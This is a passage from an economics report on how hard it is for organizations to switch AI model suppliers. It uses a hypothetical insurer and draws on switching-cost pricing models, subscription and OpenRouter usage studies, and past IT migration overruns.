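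Research on what makes AI productive suggests that a good part of the investment around an AI system might survive a change of supplier. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces recent productivity gains from AI to organization capital, the durable knowledge that a firm gains by doing the work. According to a summary from the University of Maryland's Smith School, the gain was roughly one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024 for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment. The paper calls this knowledge firm-specific, but that does not make it supplier-specific. An insurer's record of how it settles disputed water damage claims may be useless to any other insurer and still work with every AI model on the market.

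In a field experiment, 515 startups received access to advanced models and technical training, according to Harvard's D^3. A randomly chosen group of them also received case studies of how other firms had reorganized around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that this group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. Since both groups had access to the models, the difference came from knowing where to use them, and most of that knowledge should still be useful after a change of supplier. Startups have few old procedures to undo, though, so an established insurer is unlikely to gain as much.

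McElheran and colleagues' findings are less encouraging for established firms. Manufacturers that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests that the early losses were real costs, not just gaps in the statistics. On average, early adopters that survived this period later grew faster. A company that has just been through such losses may be reluctant to change supplier if it expects to go through them again, even if much of what it learned would carry over.

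### Software production lock-in

For an organization that writes its own software with AI, the list of investments also includes the way it makes and changes that software. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, gives a reason to doubt this report's earlier argument that such a firm's dependence is mild because its code remains portable. She distinguishes three kinds of dependence: on a platform through finished software, on a provider through technical infrastructure, and on a particular model or AI platform through the process of producing software. She calls the last one software production lock-in. It can arise when a firm tailors its agent workflows, evaluation procedures, knowledge bases, interfaces and development skills to one model.

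For example, the insurer might own every line of its claims software and be free to run it anywhere. If its programmers have read little of the code and change it only through instructions tuned to one supplier's programming agent, losing that agent would still slow every later change. Schieferdecker's argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how often this happens or what it costs.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI to make switching easier, partly because of shared protocols, which are common rules for connecting software. Linking ten programs directly to one another takes 45 connections, but linking each to a shared protocol takes only ten. AI can also write and repair the connections, and can produce small programs so cheaply that a firm loses little by discarding them.

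They say this requires that the cost of checking results not grow too quickly as tasks involve more programs. They also expect systems of record, such as the insurer's main database of policies and claims, to remain hard to move. Both authors founded a company that builds infrastructure of this kind, and they support their case with a model but present no data on actual switching.

They are probably right about connections, which are tedious to write but easy to test. Their argument is weaker for approvals and for what staff have learned about a model's mistakes, because a shared protocol changes neither. To find out how hard switching would be for its own software, the insurer can give a rival's programming agent a routine change to make, such as adding a field to the claims form, and compare the time its programmers need to get the result working and checked with the time the same job takes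 now.

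## Predicting what suppliers charge customers who cannot easily leave

Once the insurer has adapted to its supplier, that supplier can charge almost $6m a year before the insurer would gain by leaving. Bidders can work this out before anyone signs a contract. A supplier that expects to collect more later can afford to ask for less now, and if several suppliers reason this way, competition may give the insurer the later profit in advance through lower initial prices.

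Farrell and Klemperer review a model of this with two stages. Two identical suppliers compete for one customer, and neither can promise a later price. After the first purchase, moving to the other supplier costs the customer s. If serving the customer costs c₁ in the first stage and c₂ in the second, the prices are:

first price = c₁ − s

later price = c₂ + s

The customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, exactly as it would if switching were free.

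Suppose the insurer's first stage lasts one year, the second is a four-year renewal, and $4m a year just covers a supplier's costs. At renewal, the incumbent can charge just under $24m for the four years without losing the insurer, about $2m a year more than its costs. Every first-year bidder can foresee this extra $8m, so bidders would undercut one another until the first-year price reached minus $4m, meaning that the winner pays the insurer $4m. At any lower price, the winner would lose money over the five years.

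A price of minus $4m might mean a free year plus $4m of credits and engineering help. The five-year total is $20m, the same as five years at $4m. Farrell and Klemperer see nothing predatory in a first price below cost, since suppliers are competing for a customer who will be worth more later.

### When the early discount falls short

In the simple model, a buyer who underestimates its switching cost doesn't lose out, because the suppliers bidding for its business know what the buyer will be worth to them and compete for it anyway. Farrell and Klemperer note that the buyer's foresight matters when the suppliers' later costs differ.

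Suppose that after the first year one supplier could run the insurer's system for $3m a year, while the other would still need $4m. The cheaper supplier could charge $24m at renewal, because its rival can't go below $16m. The costlier one could charge only $20m, because its rival could offer $12m. The costlier supplier would make $4m on the renewal, so it would bid the first year down to zero. If the insurer looks only at the first year, the cheaper supplier can win by bidding slightly below zero, and the insurer pays $24m over five years. An insurer that looked ahead would see that the costlier supplier's total was $20m. It would insist that the cheaper supplier pay it $4m in the first year, bringing that total to $20m as well, which the cheaper supplier could still afford.

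The discount also falls short if the suppliers, like the buyer, underestimate the switching cost. They might all expect $8m and bid accordingly, but during the first year the insurer ties more of its work to the system than anyone planned, and the switching cost turns out to be $12m. The renewal could then cost $28m, and the five years $24m in total. A supplier that had committed to a renewal price couldn't raise it to exploit the higher switching cost.

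Even a correct discount may be hard to pay. A supplier that gave $4m in cash to anyone who signed would attract customers who wanted the money and planned to leave. Offering credits and engineering instead helps avoid this, but they may be worth less to the buyer than they cost the supplier. If the insurer would have paid only $2.5m for its $4m package, its five years effectively cost $21.5m. Suppliers may also spend their expected profits on advertising, which leaves customers worse off without making the suppliers richer.

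Low introductory prices also distort how much people use. In Klemperer's example, a printer is sold below cost but its ink is expensive, so people buy too good a printer and then print too little. Similarly, an insurer that gets a year of AI free might build it into tasks that aren't worth doing at the renewal price.

All of this assumes real competition for the first contract. In the model, two equally good bidders are enough, and adding a third changes nothing. But if only one supplier met the insurer's security requirements, it could charge $4m or more in the first year and still ask for $24m at renewal, for a total of at least $28m. The same is true if the insurer receives three bids but could never approve two of the suppliers.

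### When everyone pays the same price

The two-stage pattern is clearest when a supplier can charge new and existing customers different prices, as it can when it negotiates each contract. New and existing customers pay the same under a published price list, so the supplier has to choose one price that earns money from existing customers without putting off new ones.

Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs usually raise prices in this case. A supplier with many locked-in customers, which they call a "fat cat", loses a lot of revenue by cutting its price, so it tends to price high and leave new customers to smaller rivals. The rivals benefit from its high price and have a reason not to compete too hard, since a supplier that loses locked-in customers now will compete more aggressively later.

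Customers' expectations can also give suppliers less reason to cut prices. Someone choosing a product for years will respond strongly to a price cut that looks permanent, but only weakly to one that looks temporary. Customers therefore respond less to a cut if they understand that the supplier will raise its price once it has won more of them.

### The argument that switching costs can lower prices

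*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) challenged this presumption. In its basic model, two firms sell different products over many periods to a customer whose tastes vary, so the customer sometimes switches despite the cost. Each unit costs 0.50 to make, and the customer pays 1.81 on average when there is no switching cost. The average price falls to 1.44 when the switching cost is 2 and is about the same at 3, where the customer stays with the same firm 77% of the time. At a switching cost of 4, the average price is above 1.81. If the firms ignore the future, the average price rises with the switching cost throughout.

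They then estimated switching costs from household purchases of orange juice and margarine in a Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. The average cost was 19% of the price for juice and 13% for margarine. Adding these costs to the model lowered the computed price of Tropicana slightly, from $1.79 to $1.77. They also tried multiplying their estimated costs by as much as four, which still left the average below the price of the product. In one version, Tropicana's price had risen above its starting level by the time they tripled the costs. These tests don't support the draft's conclusion that the result extends to switching costs of up to four times the purchase price.

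In *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, Cabral (2012) proved more generally that, when suppliers can charge locked-in customers a separate price, a small switching cost lowers the average price customers pay. Switching costs let the incumbent charge more, which Cabral calls harvesting, but they also make both suppliers compete harder for the next sale because it brings later profits, which he calls investing. When the switching cost is small, harvesting raises the incumbent's price and lowers the challenger's by about the same amount. The two sell almost equally often, so these changes nearly cancel in the average, while investing lowers both prices. When the switching cost is large, the incumbent makes nearly every sale, so the average is close to its high price.

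One of Cabral's examples makes this easy to calculate. The suppliers are equally good, production costs nothing, and customers don't look ahead. From his equations, the average price is:

average price = ½ − ⅔δs + ²⁄₉s²

Here s is the switching cost, measured on a scale where customer tastes span one unit, and δ is what a supplier would pay now for a dollar of profit next period. The negative term comes from investing and the last term from harvesting. If δ is 0.5, the average price falls from 0.5 to 0.375 as s rises to 0.75, then climbs back to 0.5 at s = 1.5, where customers stop switching. If δ is 0.9, suppliers are more patient and compete much harder, so the average price at s = 1.5 is only 0.1.

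The result also depends on the suppliers being similar. If one is clearly better for a particular customer, switching costs raise the average price unless the suppliers are patient enough. Cabral (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing in Customer Markets with Switching Costs*, concludes that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive markets even less competitive. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* (2015) reports that when each supplier charges all its customers the same price, switching costs raise prices if market shares are sufficiently unequal. Rhodes, an Oxford economist, finds that switching costs can raise or lower long-run prices and are more likely to raise prices in the short run.

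Suppliers create small switching costs even though these can reduce their profits. Cabral argues that each of two competing suppliers gains by making its own product slightly harder to leave, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both do it. Customers don't necessarily benefit from the lower prices either, because some still incur switching costs.

The insurer's switching cost of $8m is twice the annual fee. In Dubé and colleagues' basic example, the average price rises above its starting level when the switching cost is roughly twice the original price. With a four-year contract, the same $8m is only half the fee, which is below that threshold, though a supplier may care less about winning a renewal that is four years away. These models are too simple to settle which side of the threshold the insurer is on. The dispute is over the average price, since in Cabral's model, as in Farrell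 and Klemperer's, the incumbent still charges its existing customer more than a challenger would.

The most relevant market evidence comes from toll-free telephone numbers. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices when customers became able to keep their number after changing phone company. They cut prices more on larger contracts, probably because larger users had been more locked in. This needn't contradict Dubé and colleagues, because reducing a switching cost should lower prices if the cost was high to begin with, as Shin and Sudhir point out in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2009). A large AI customer with years of work built around one model is probably more like those phone customers than like the juice buyers Dubé and colleagues studied.

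### What happens when a subscriber's card expires

The models are little help in estimating how much a supplier gains from customers who stay without really wanting to. Subscription length doesn't measure this, because satisfied customers stay too. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) avoided this problem by studying what happened when a subscriber's payment card was replaced.

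A subscriber who does nothing keeps paying until their payment card is replaced. The service then usually needs the new card details, so doing nothing cancels the subscription. Cards expiring or going missing has little to do with how much anyone likes a newspaper or a streaming service. If subscribers stayed only because they were satisfied, cancellations shouldn't jump in the month the card is replaced.

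Cancellations jumped for all ten American services in the study. About 2% of the original subscribers left in a typical month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. The jump came after six, twelve or eighteen months, depending on when the card was replaced, so people weren't simply getting bored after a set time. Some subscribers may have moved the payment to another card, which would appear in the data as a cancellation. But spending on groceries and petrol soon recovered fully on the new cards, which suggests that people hadn't abandoned these accounts.

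Einav and colleagues fitted two explanations to the data. If people forget to cancel, they actively consider a subscription in only 18% of months on average, and this raises the seller's revenue by 87%. If they are avoiding the trouble of cancelling, revenue rises by 120%. The researchers summarize this as roughly doubling revenue, but under the first explanation the increase ranged from 14% to 230% across the ten services. The data can't show which explanation is right.

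The extra revenue comes from people staying longer at the same price, so the study doesn't show that suppliers can double what they charge. It also treats the original group of subscribers as fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment with a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so customers partly anticipate that they will be slow to cancel.

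There are good reasons not to apply the study's figure to the insurer. The study left out business cards and services sold mainly on long-term contracts, and the insurer is unlikely to forget a $4m contract that someone has to approve and a manager sees at renewal. But the insurer's switching cost is mostly real work, which it would still have to do after noticing the bill. Individual AI subscriptions that employees charge to a company account are closer to the ones in the study. A company could make these lapse every six months unless someone asks to keep them. In the study's models, such a rule would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

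### Checking AI suppliers' offers

Free credits that run out after a year fit the first stage of the two-stage model well. A discount for a minimum spend is different, because it ties the customer by contract before the customer has adapted anything. Farrell and Klemperer group such loyalty discounts with frequent-flyer schemes. Negotiated AI contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't easily check whether early discounts match what suppliers collect later.

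OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's weekly limits don't settle the question either. Both changes concerned published terms, and the model doesn't predict that suppliers will treat existing customers separately in such terms.

When AI gets cheaper, a supplier can also profit from a customer's dependence without raising its price. Suppose rivals cut their fee for the insurer's work from $4m to $2m a year and the incumbent's costs fall by as much. Switching would cost the insurer $8m, or $2m a year over the four years left, so the highest fee worth paying to stay falls to $4m a year, which is what it already pays. The insurer might think it had been treated well because its fee hadn't risen, although it was paying $2m a year more than a new customer. It would need a rival's quote for the same work at today's prices to find this out, because last year's bill would show the same fee.

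## Measuring how often customers change AI models

Suppose the insurer renews its $4m contract although a rival has offered to do the same work for $1.9m a year less. The offer would save $7.6m over the remaining four years, but moving would cost $8m, so the insurer stays. Another insurer might face no moving costs but value its present system at $2m a year more than the rival's. It would also renew at that price, and both insurers would leave for a discount of $2.1m a year. Nobody could tell from the renewals which insurer faced the $8m cost, although only that insurer would gain from making its work easier to move.

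Frequent switching is just as hard to interpret. Customers switch when the gain exceeds the switching cost, so they may switch often because switching costs are low or because new models are much better than old ones. Rare switching may only mean that rival models are similar. For example, a driver who always goes to the same petrol station when another nearby charges the same prices isn't locked in.

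### Separating preference from the cost of leaving

Economists use the term "state dependence" for the effect of an earlier choice on a later one. To detect it, they look for events that would affect satisfied customers and stuck customers differently.

| Event | If customers prefer the product | If leaving is costly |
|---|---|---|
| New customers choose at the same time | They choose it about as often as existing customers do | They choose it less often |
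| A rival's free trial ends | Most who tried the rival go back | Many stay with the rival |
| Moving becomes cheaper | Few leave | More leave |
| The supplier withdraws a product, then restores it | Most return to it | Many stay with the replacement |

Suppose 90 of a supplier's 100 existing customers renew, but only 50 of 100 similar new customers choose it. The gap suggests that many existing customers would choose another supplier if they were starting again. But the existing customers may instead have joined for a reason that still holds and that the new customers don't share.

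Temporary price cuts are harder to find for AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines prices on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Prices of closed models, whose suppliers don't release the weights, changed in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. In one exception, xAI offered some free use of its models for a time in 2025. A researcher who followed individual accounts could check whether the programmers attracted by the offer stayed once they had to pay.

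Viard's study of phone numbers relied on a change that made it easier to switch providers. The tool in OpenAI's Codex for importing sessions from Claude Code could be studied in a similar way, because it made leaving Claude Code easier without changing either company's models.

OpenAI nearly ran the withdrawal test by accident in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users felt the loss personally, and one Reddit complaint received 10,000 upvotes. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would come back. OpenAI had already moved these users to the new model, so the effort of switching can't explain why they wanted to return. But complaints come from the people who care most, so a better measure would be the share of all users who chose GPT-4o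 again when it returned. An attachment formed over months of use is also hard to classify, because a new user wouldn't have it.

Replaced payment cards, which Einav and colleagues used to study subscriptions, could provide a similar test for AI services.

### Subscribers who stop paying

In *Competition in Generative AI* (2026), Egan, Russel and colleagues tracked payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI using card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. Their main analysis included only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that the records came from that person's main card. This left 82 million consumers, according to Nordqvist's *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (2026). In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four services, nearly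 all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less.

Annual retention, the share of subscribers still paying after a year, ranged from 20% to 45% across the providers, with OpenAI the highest. A Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究* (2026), adds that 77% of OpenAI's subscribers were still paying after one month, and that Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70% of theirs for a year.

If OpenAI had gone on losing 23% of its remaining subscribers every month, only 4% would have been left after a year. The average monthly loss after the first month was much lower:

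monthly loss = 1 − (45 ÷ 77)^(1/11) ≈ 5%

The retention figures fit two explanations. People who disliked the service may have left early, so that mostly satisfied ones remained. The service may also have become harder to leave as saved conversations built up.

Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers face low switching costs and see little difference between the services. Their best evidence is that switching rises around major model releases, when people have something specific to switch to. They also fitted a demand model to separate two reasons someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. The person may like AI in general, or may find that each service makes the other more useful. Following the same people over time helps to distinguish these reasons. Roughly speaking, people who simply like AI may pay for one service and later the other, while people who value the combination tend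 to start and stop paying for both together.

According to the model, consumers differ much more in how much they value AI overall than in which provider they prefer. Having one service makes a second less valuable, and this substitution has grown stronger as the services have become more capable. 凤凰网 reports that, by the model's estimate, a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose 46% of its paying users. A supplier with customers that sensitive to price has little opportunity for hold-up.

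Subscribers who stop paying may not have switched to a rival. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription can keep using the free version, which the card records don't capture. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes an attorney, Jonathan Gropper, who argues that advanced users keep several subscriptions and move between them. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was common but had become less so.

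Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* also uses card data but reports much higher retention, at 89% for ChatGPT after one quarter and 74% after three, and nearly 85% for Anthropic after one. At a loss of 5% a month, the OpenAI figure in Egan and colleagues' study would be about 52% after nine months, so the shorter period explains only about a quarter of the gap between that study's 45% and Earnest's 74%.

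The rest may come from how each study counts customers. If Earnest counts anyone who paid during a quarter, a person who subscribed on 20 March, paid again on 20 April and then cancelled would appear as retained after one quarter. Earnest also notes that some former ChatGPT customers come back, and counting them as retained would raise the later figures. Its figures are undated, so they may describe a time when ChatGPT had fewer good rivals. However, card data can also understate retention, because a subscriber who starts paying through a different channel can appear to have left.

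Lisa compares the consumer figures with a median of 91% for companies selling software to businesses, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The 91% measures revenue, so one large customer that stays can outweigh many small ones that leave. Egan and colleagues left out enterprise accounts. A person with a $20 subscription doesn't need a compliance department's approval to change it, so the insurer can learn very little about its own $8m from the low consumer retention.

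### New models from the same supplier

For business use, Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's published figures on tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers measure and charge for use. The ten leading models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading supplier also changed. Anthropic's share reached 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took share from both after releasing a cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August.

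Counting the customers who leave a model overstates how many leave its supplier, because a customer who moves to the same supplier's newer version is counted as leaving. Tunguz reports in *the ai colander* that models keep between less than 10% and about 40% of their customers to the fifth month, but some of the lost customers may still be paying the same company.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's records, found that Anthropic received more than 60% of programming-related spending for most of the study period, and that its share first fell below that level in the week of 17 November 2025. During 2025, the leading Claude model for programming changed from 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5. Many programmers therefore probably changed models several times without changing supplier. An insurer that did the same would have to redo its version-specific work each time, but could keep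 what it had built around the supplier.

The result also depends on whether researchers count tokens or money. Demirer and colleagues counted tokens and found that Grok Code Fast 1 had displaced Anthropic's models as programmers' first choice. *State of AI* left xAI out of its chart of programming suppliers because xAI had temporarily offered its model for free.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 to see where a new model's users come from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, but without a visible fall in use of the other models he compared. Demirer and colleagues later found that Claude 4 Sonnet also drew its users mainly from its predecessor,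 Claude 3.7.

This method, an interrupted time series, compares use before and after a date and assumes that nothing else important happened around then. A large app that joined OpenRouter in the same week could distort the result. Totals can also hide customers moving in both directions. If a thousand customers left GPT-4o for Claude and a thousand similar ones arrived from elsewhere, GPT-4o's total use would stay the same.

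Consumer data raise the same problem. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) reports that launches by competing AI assistants appear to enlarge the whole market. According to a summary in the University of Maryland's *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, the study used app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found little sign that the leading ones took users from each other. That needn't contradict the rise in switching that Egan and colleagues found, since a launch can bring in many newcomers while some paying customers switch.

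Fradkin was puzzled that Claude kept its users when switching seemed easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. He suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, a stronger brand, or better integration with certain programming tools. If integration is the reason, some of what looks like loyalty is a switching cost, because a customer would have to rebuild the integration with Gemini.

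### Paying more for closed models

The same puzzle appears on a larger scale in the price of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, controlling for their scores on a combined set of tests and several other features. In their statistical model, being open lowered the logarithm of the price by about 2, which makes an open model about 87% cheaper than a similar closed one (e⁻² ≈ 0.13). The paper rounds this to about 90%. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and was back at 25% by December.

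*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites OpenRouter figures for May to September 2025, when closed models handled roughly 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The paper treats the heavy use of closed models despite their higher price as evidence of switching costs.

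The argument would be stronger if the figures came from somewhere other than OpenRouter, where the paper describes switching as relatively frictionless. Customers there may still have to retest their prompts, but the technical difficulty of moving is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss important differences, or that customers may worry about privacy and support. These explanations seem at least as likely. A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. For example, a company that handles a million cases a year and spends $500 correcting each mistake would lose $5m a year from one extra mistake in every hundred cases.

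Price isn't decisive even between hosts of the same open model, where a 1% price cut is associated with only about 1.1% more use. But some customers switch when the saving is large enough. For example, Lindy, a startup mentioned in the financial-markets paper, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

### Why having three models may not help

Large companies often say they use several suppliers. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report a survey for the venture capital firm a16z of 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500m. The share of companies using or testing at least three model families had risen to 81%, from 68% less than a year before.

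Testing explains much of this. Anthropic's models were in production at 44% of the companies and in testing or production at more than 63%, so roughly three in ten of the companies counted as using Anthropic were only testing its models.

Wang and colleagues also say that switching costs are rising, citing customers who still use older OpenAI models because those models "work well enough". That could be lock-in, but a company may also keep an older model because it doesn't need a better one. Executives gave more direct reasons for staying with established suppliers, including integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. When they had the choice, 65% of companies preferred such suppliers.

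The claim may well be right, but the survey doesn't measure switching costs. Its sample wasn't random and may over-represent companies that are further ahead with AI. The authors also disclose that a16z invests in AI companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI would benefit if early customers found it hard to leave.

Several business leaders told Axios, for *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch. Switching costs could still be rising. A company that expects leaving to become harder has good reason to refuse a long contract, but a short contract doesn't make its prompts or approvals easier to move.

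Usage records suggest that most companies rely on one model much more than the survey implies. Demirer and colleagues studied which models companies used through Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, but most of those using several sent more than 90% of their work to one. The researchers think most of the companies using several models were experimenting.

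Most of the use in Azure's records was of OpenAI's models, so a company using two models may have been using two versions from the same supplier. The records also omit purchases made elsewhere, so a company that bought Claude outside Azure would look as if it used only OpenAI.

Regular use of three suppliers doesn't show that a customer could replace one with another. The insurer might use one model for claims, another for programming and a third for marketing emails. If it lost the claims model, the other two would have no instructions for claims, no approval to handle them and no record of doing so accurately. Wang and colleagues found this sort of division, with OpenAI leading in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis.

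The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, illustrates the problem. It is the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal suppliers score 5,000. If a company gives three equally large tasks to three different suppliers, its overall score is about 3,300, but each task scores 10,000. Demirer and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on OpenRouter. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000, while the score for all uses together was much lower.

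A survey about dependence should therefore ask, for each task, which other models the company has tested and approved and how long it would take to move the work to one of them. An insurer with two models approved for claims can switch models for that work more easily than one with five models it has never tested on claims.

### Who uses a routing service

OpenRouter provides much of the evidence on switching between suppliers, but its customers are unusual. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used OpenRouter's anonymized account records from January 2024 to April 2026. They found that 70% of accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. They count each version as a separate model, so the average includes upgrades. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the AI tokens used worldwide.

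OpenRouter customers can change models with very little programming, because the connection stays the same. The service also attracts people who want to change models, since someone content with a single model would have less reason to pay its 5.5% fee on credits. Demirer and colleagues describe its main customers as app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented. Nearly half of recent use was for programming, and programmers can often check a new model's work by running the code. A startup may also have no compliance department and few staff to retrain.

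These customers probably switch models more readily than an insurer would, even one that used OpenRouter. OpenRouter would simplify the technical connection to a new model, but the insurer's claims handlers would still have to learn what mistakes that model makes.

The same bias makes some of the OpenRouter findings more useful. Because switching is so easy there, customers who stay with a supplier are more likely to be staying because they like its models. When Claude's users moved to the next Claude instead of a cheaper rival, much of that was probably preference. The insurer might also keep its present supplier if moving cost nothing. Its renewals would then look the same as they do now, but the supplier could no longer charge it $6m a year.

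## Estimating replacement cost from past software migrations

The insurer's $8m replacement cost is a forecast. Its staff listed what they would have to redo and priced each item, so the total leaves out any work they didn't think of. The insurer might do better to ask how other companies' final bills for software migrations compared with their estimates.

Reference-class forecasting estimates a project from the record of similar ones. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives the steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their results, and compare the new project with it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the theory behind the method, called this taking an "outside view". *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method's first practical use to 2004, when the British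 government adopted it for large transport projects. The record for railways implied that planners willing to accept a 50% risk of going over budget should add 40% to their estimate, and that those who wanted a lower risk should add more.

### How far IT projects exceed their budgets

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects from a sample completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had expected. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few went far over budget. The worst was a small piece of workflow software budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

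Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns followed a power law. Under a power law very large values are rare, but far less rare than under a bell curve. From the paper's figures:

share of these projects costing more than x times the estimate = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

About 41% of the projects that more than doubled in cost also more than quadrupled, and 12% cost over ten times the estimate. The paper counts 495 projects in this group, which is 10.6% of the sample. It also gives the share as 26.5%, which is hard to reconcile with either the count or the average of 1.8.

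If the insurer's move belongs in this class, it has roughly a 10.6% chance of costing more than $16m, a 4.3% chance of costing more than $32m and a 1.3% chance of costing more than $80m. The last figure is probably too low, because the data contain more overruns above ten times the estimate than the formula predicts.

The insurer can keep $8m as its median estimate, because the median project came in on budget. The average matters more for deciding whether to leave. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, which puts the insurer's expected cost at $14.4m and raises the highest fee worth paying from $6m to $7.6m a year. A supplier that knows how often these projects go wrong can make the same calculation.

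The estimate depends a good deal on which class of past projects it is based on. Private-sector projects cost 1.4 times their estimates on average, which would give the insurer an expected cost of $11.2m and a ceiling of $6.8m a year. Large business-management systems, which handle tasks such as finance and payroll, averaged 1.3 times their estimates. But one huge overrun can move a group's average, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between types of project in how the largest overruns were distributed. Replacements of AI systems, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, are still too few to form their own class.

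The researchers suggest that the long tail comes from connections between components, since a problem in one can spread to everything that depends on it. They simulated a system of 300 components in which about half had no connections and one was connected to 75 others. A single overrun, starting at random, was enough to produce a power law. The simulation assumed that each overrun passed on in full to connected components, so it shows that the mechanism could work but not that it caused the overruns in the data. The insurer still has a reason to find out which part of its claims system the most other parts rely on, and to take the most care in pricing that part.

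### Queensland, Birmingham, TSB and Amazon

In 2007 the Australian state of Queensland hired IBM to replace several departments' systems, beginning with the payroll for its health workers. The old payroll's supplier had announced that it would stop servicing the software after 30 June 2008, so the state was in a hurry. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, gives a contract price of A$6.2m for the health payroll and a due date of 31 July 2008. The system went live in March 2010, after ten aborted attempts, and IBM received A$25.7m. Many staff then got the wrong pay or none. The state needed about 1,000 employees to process the data for each fortnight's pay, and expected the system to cost about A$1.2bn over the next eight years. That is more than forty times what IBM received, though any payroll would have had some running costs.

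The state and IBM had allowed about a month to agree on what the new system had to do. IBM started from a payroll built for the state's housing department, which had only a few groups of pay rules, while the health department had 221. Chesterman thought the best way to find out what the system needed to do would have been to sit with the payroll clerks and watch them work, but nobody did because it would have taken too long. The state and IBM later agreed to about 220 changes to the contract, and when the system failed its tests, they relaxed the standards for passing.

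An organization replacing an AI model may face the same kind of deadline. Developers who used GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's API had three months to move to another model, less than half the time Queensland had between signing its contract and the planned launch.

Birmingham City Council, in England, had used SAP's software since 1999 and had customized it to fit its own procedures. When it moved to Oracle's cloud software, it meant to adopt Oracle's standard way of working but instead altered the new software to match the old procedures, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*, which summarizes a review by the accountants Grant Thornton. The council also did little to prepare the people who would use the system. The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon* reports that the council planned to spend £19m, including £1m for contingencies, and to launch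 in February 2021.

Birmingham City Council's Oracle system went live in April 2022 with poor data and too little testing, and the council lost adequate control of its finances. The Stack puts the cost at £144m. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) gives £128.1m as of November 2026. Even at the lower figure, the overrun is about ten times the £10.9m that the council had hoped to save over nine years. Computer Weekly reported that Grant Thornton's Mark Stocks told councillors "there was an optimism bias" in the decision to go live. A forecast based on other councils' projects would have partly guarded against that bias, though the review also found that officials were uncomfortable passing on bad news.

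TSB, a British bank, had been renting systems from its former owner, Lloyds. It spent more than four years planning and testing its move to a new platform, and IT Europa reports that the bank moved some functions, such as cash machines and card payments, in stages. In April 2018 it moved five million customers at once. Up to 1.9 million of them could not bank online, some for several weeks. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that the bank's IT provider, Sabis, had recommended testing only one of the data centres to avoid interrupting the cash machines.

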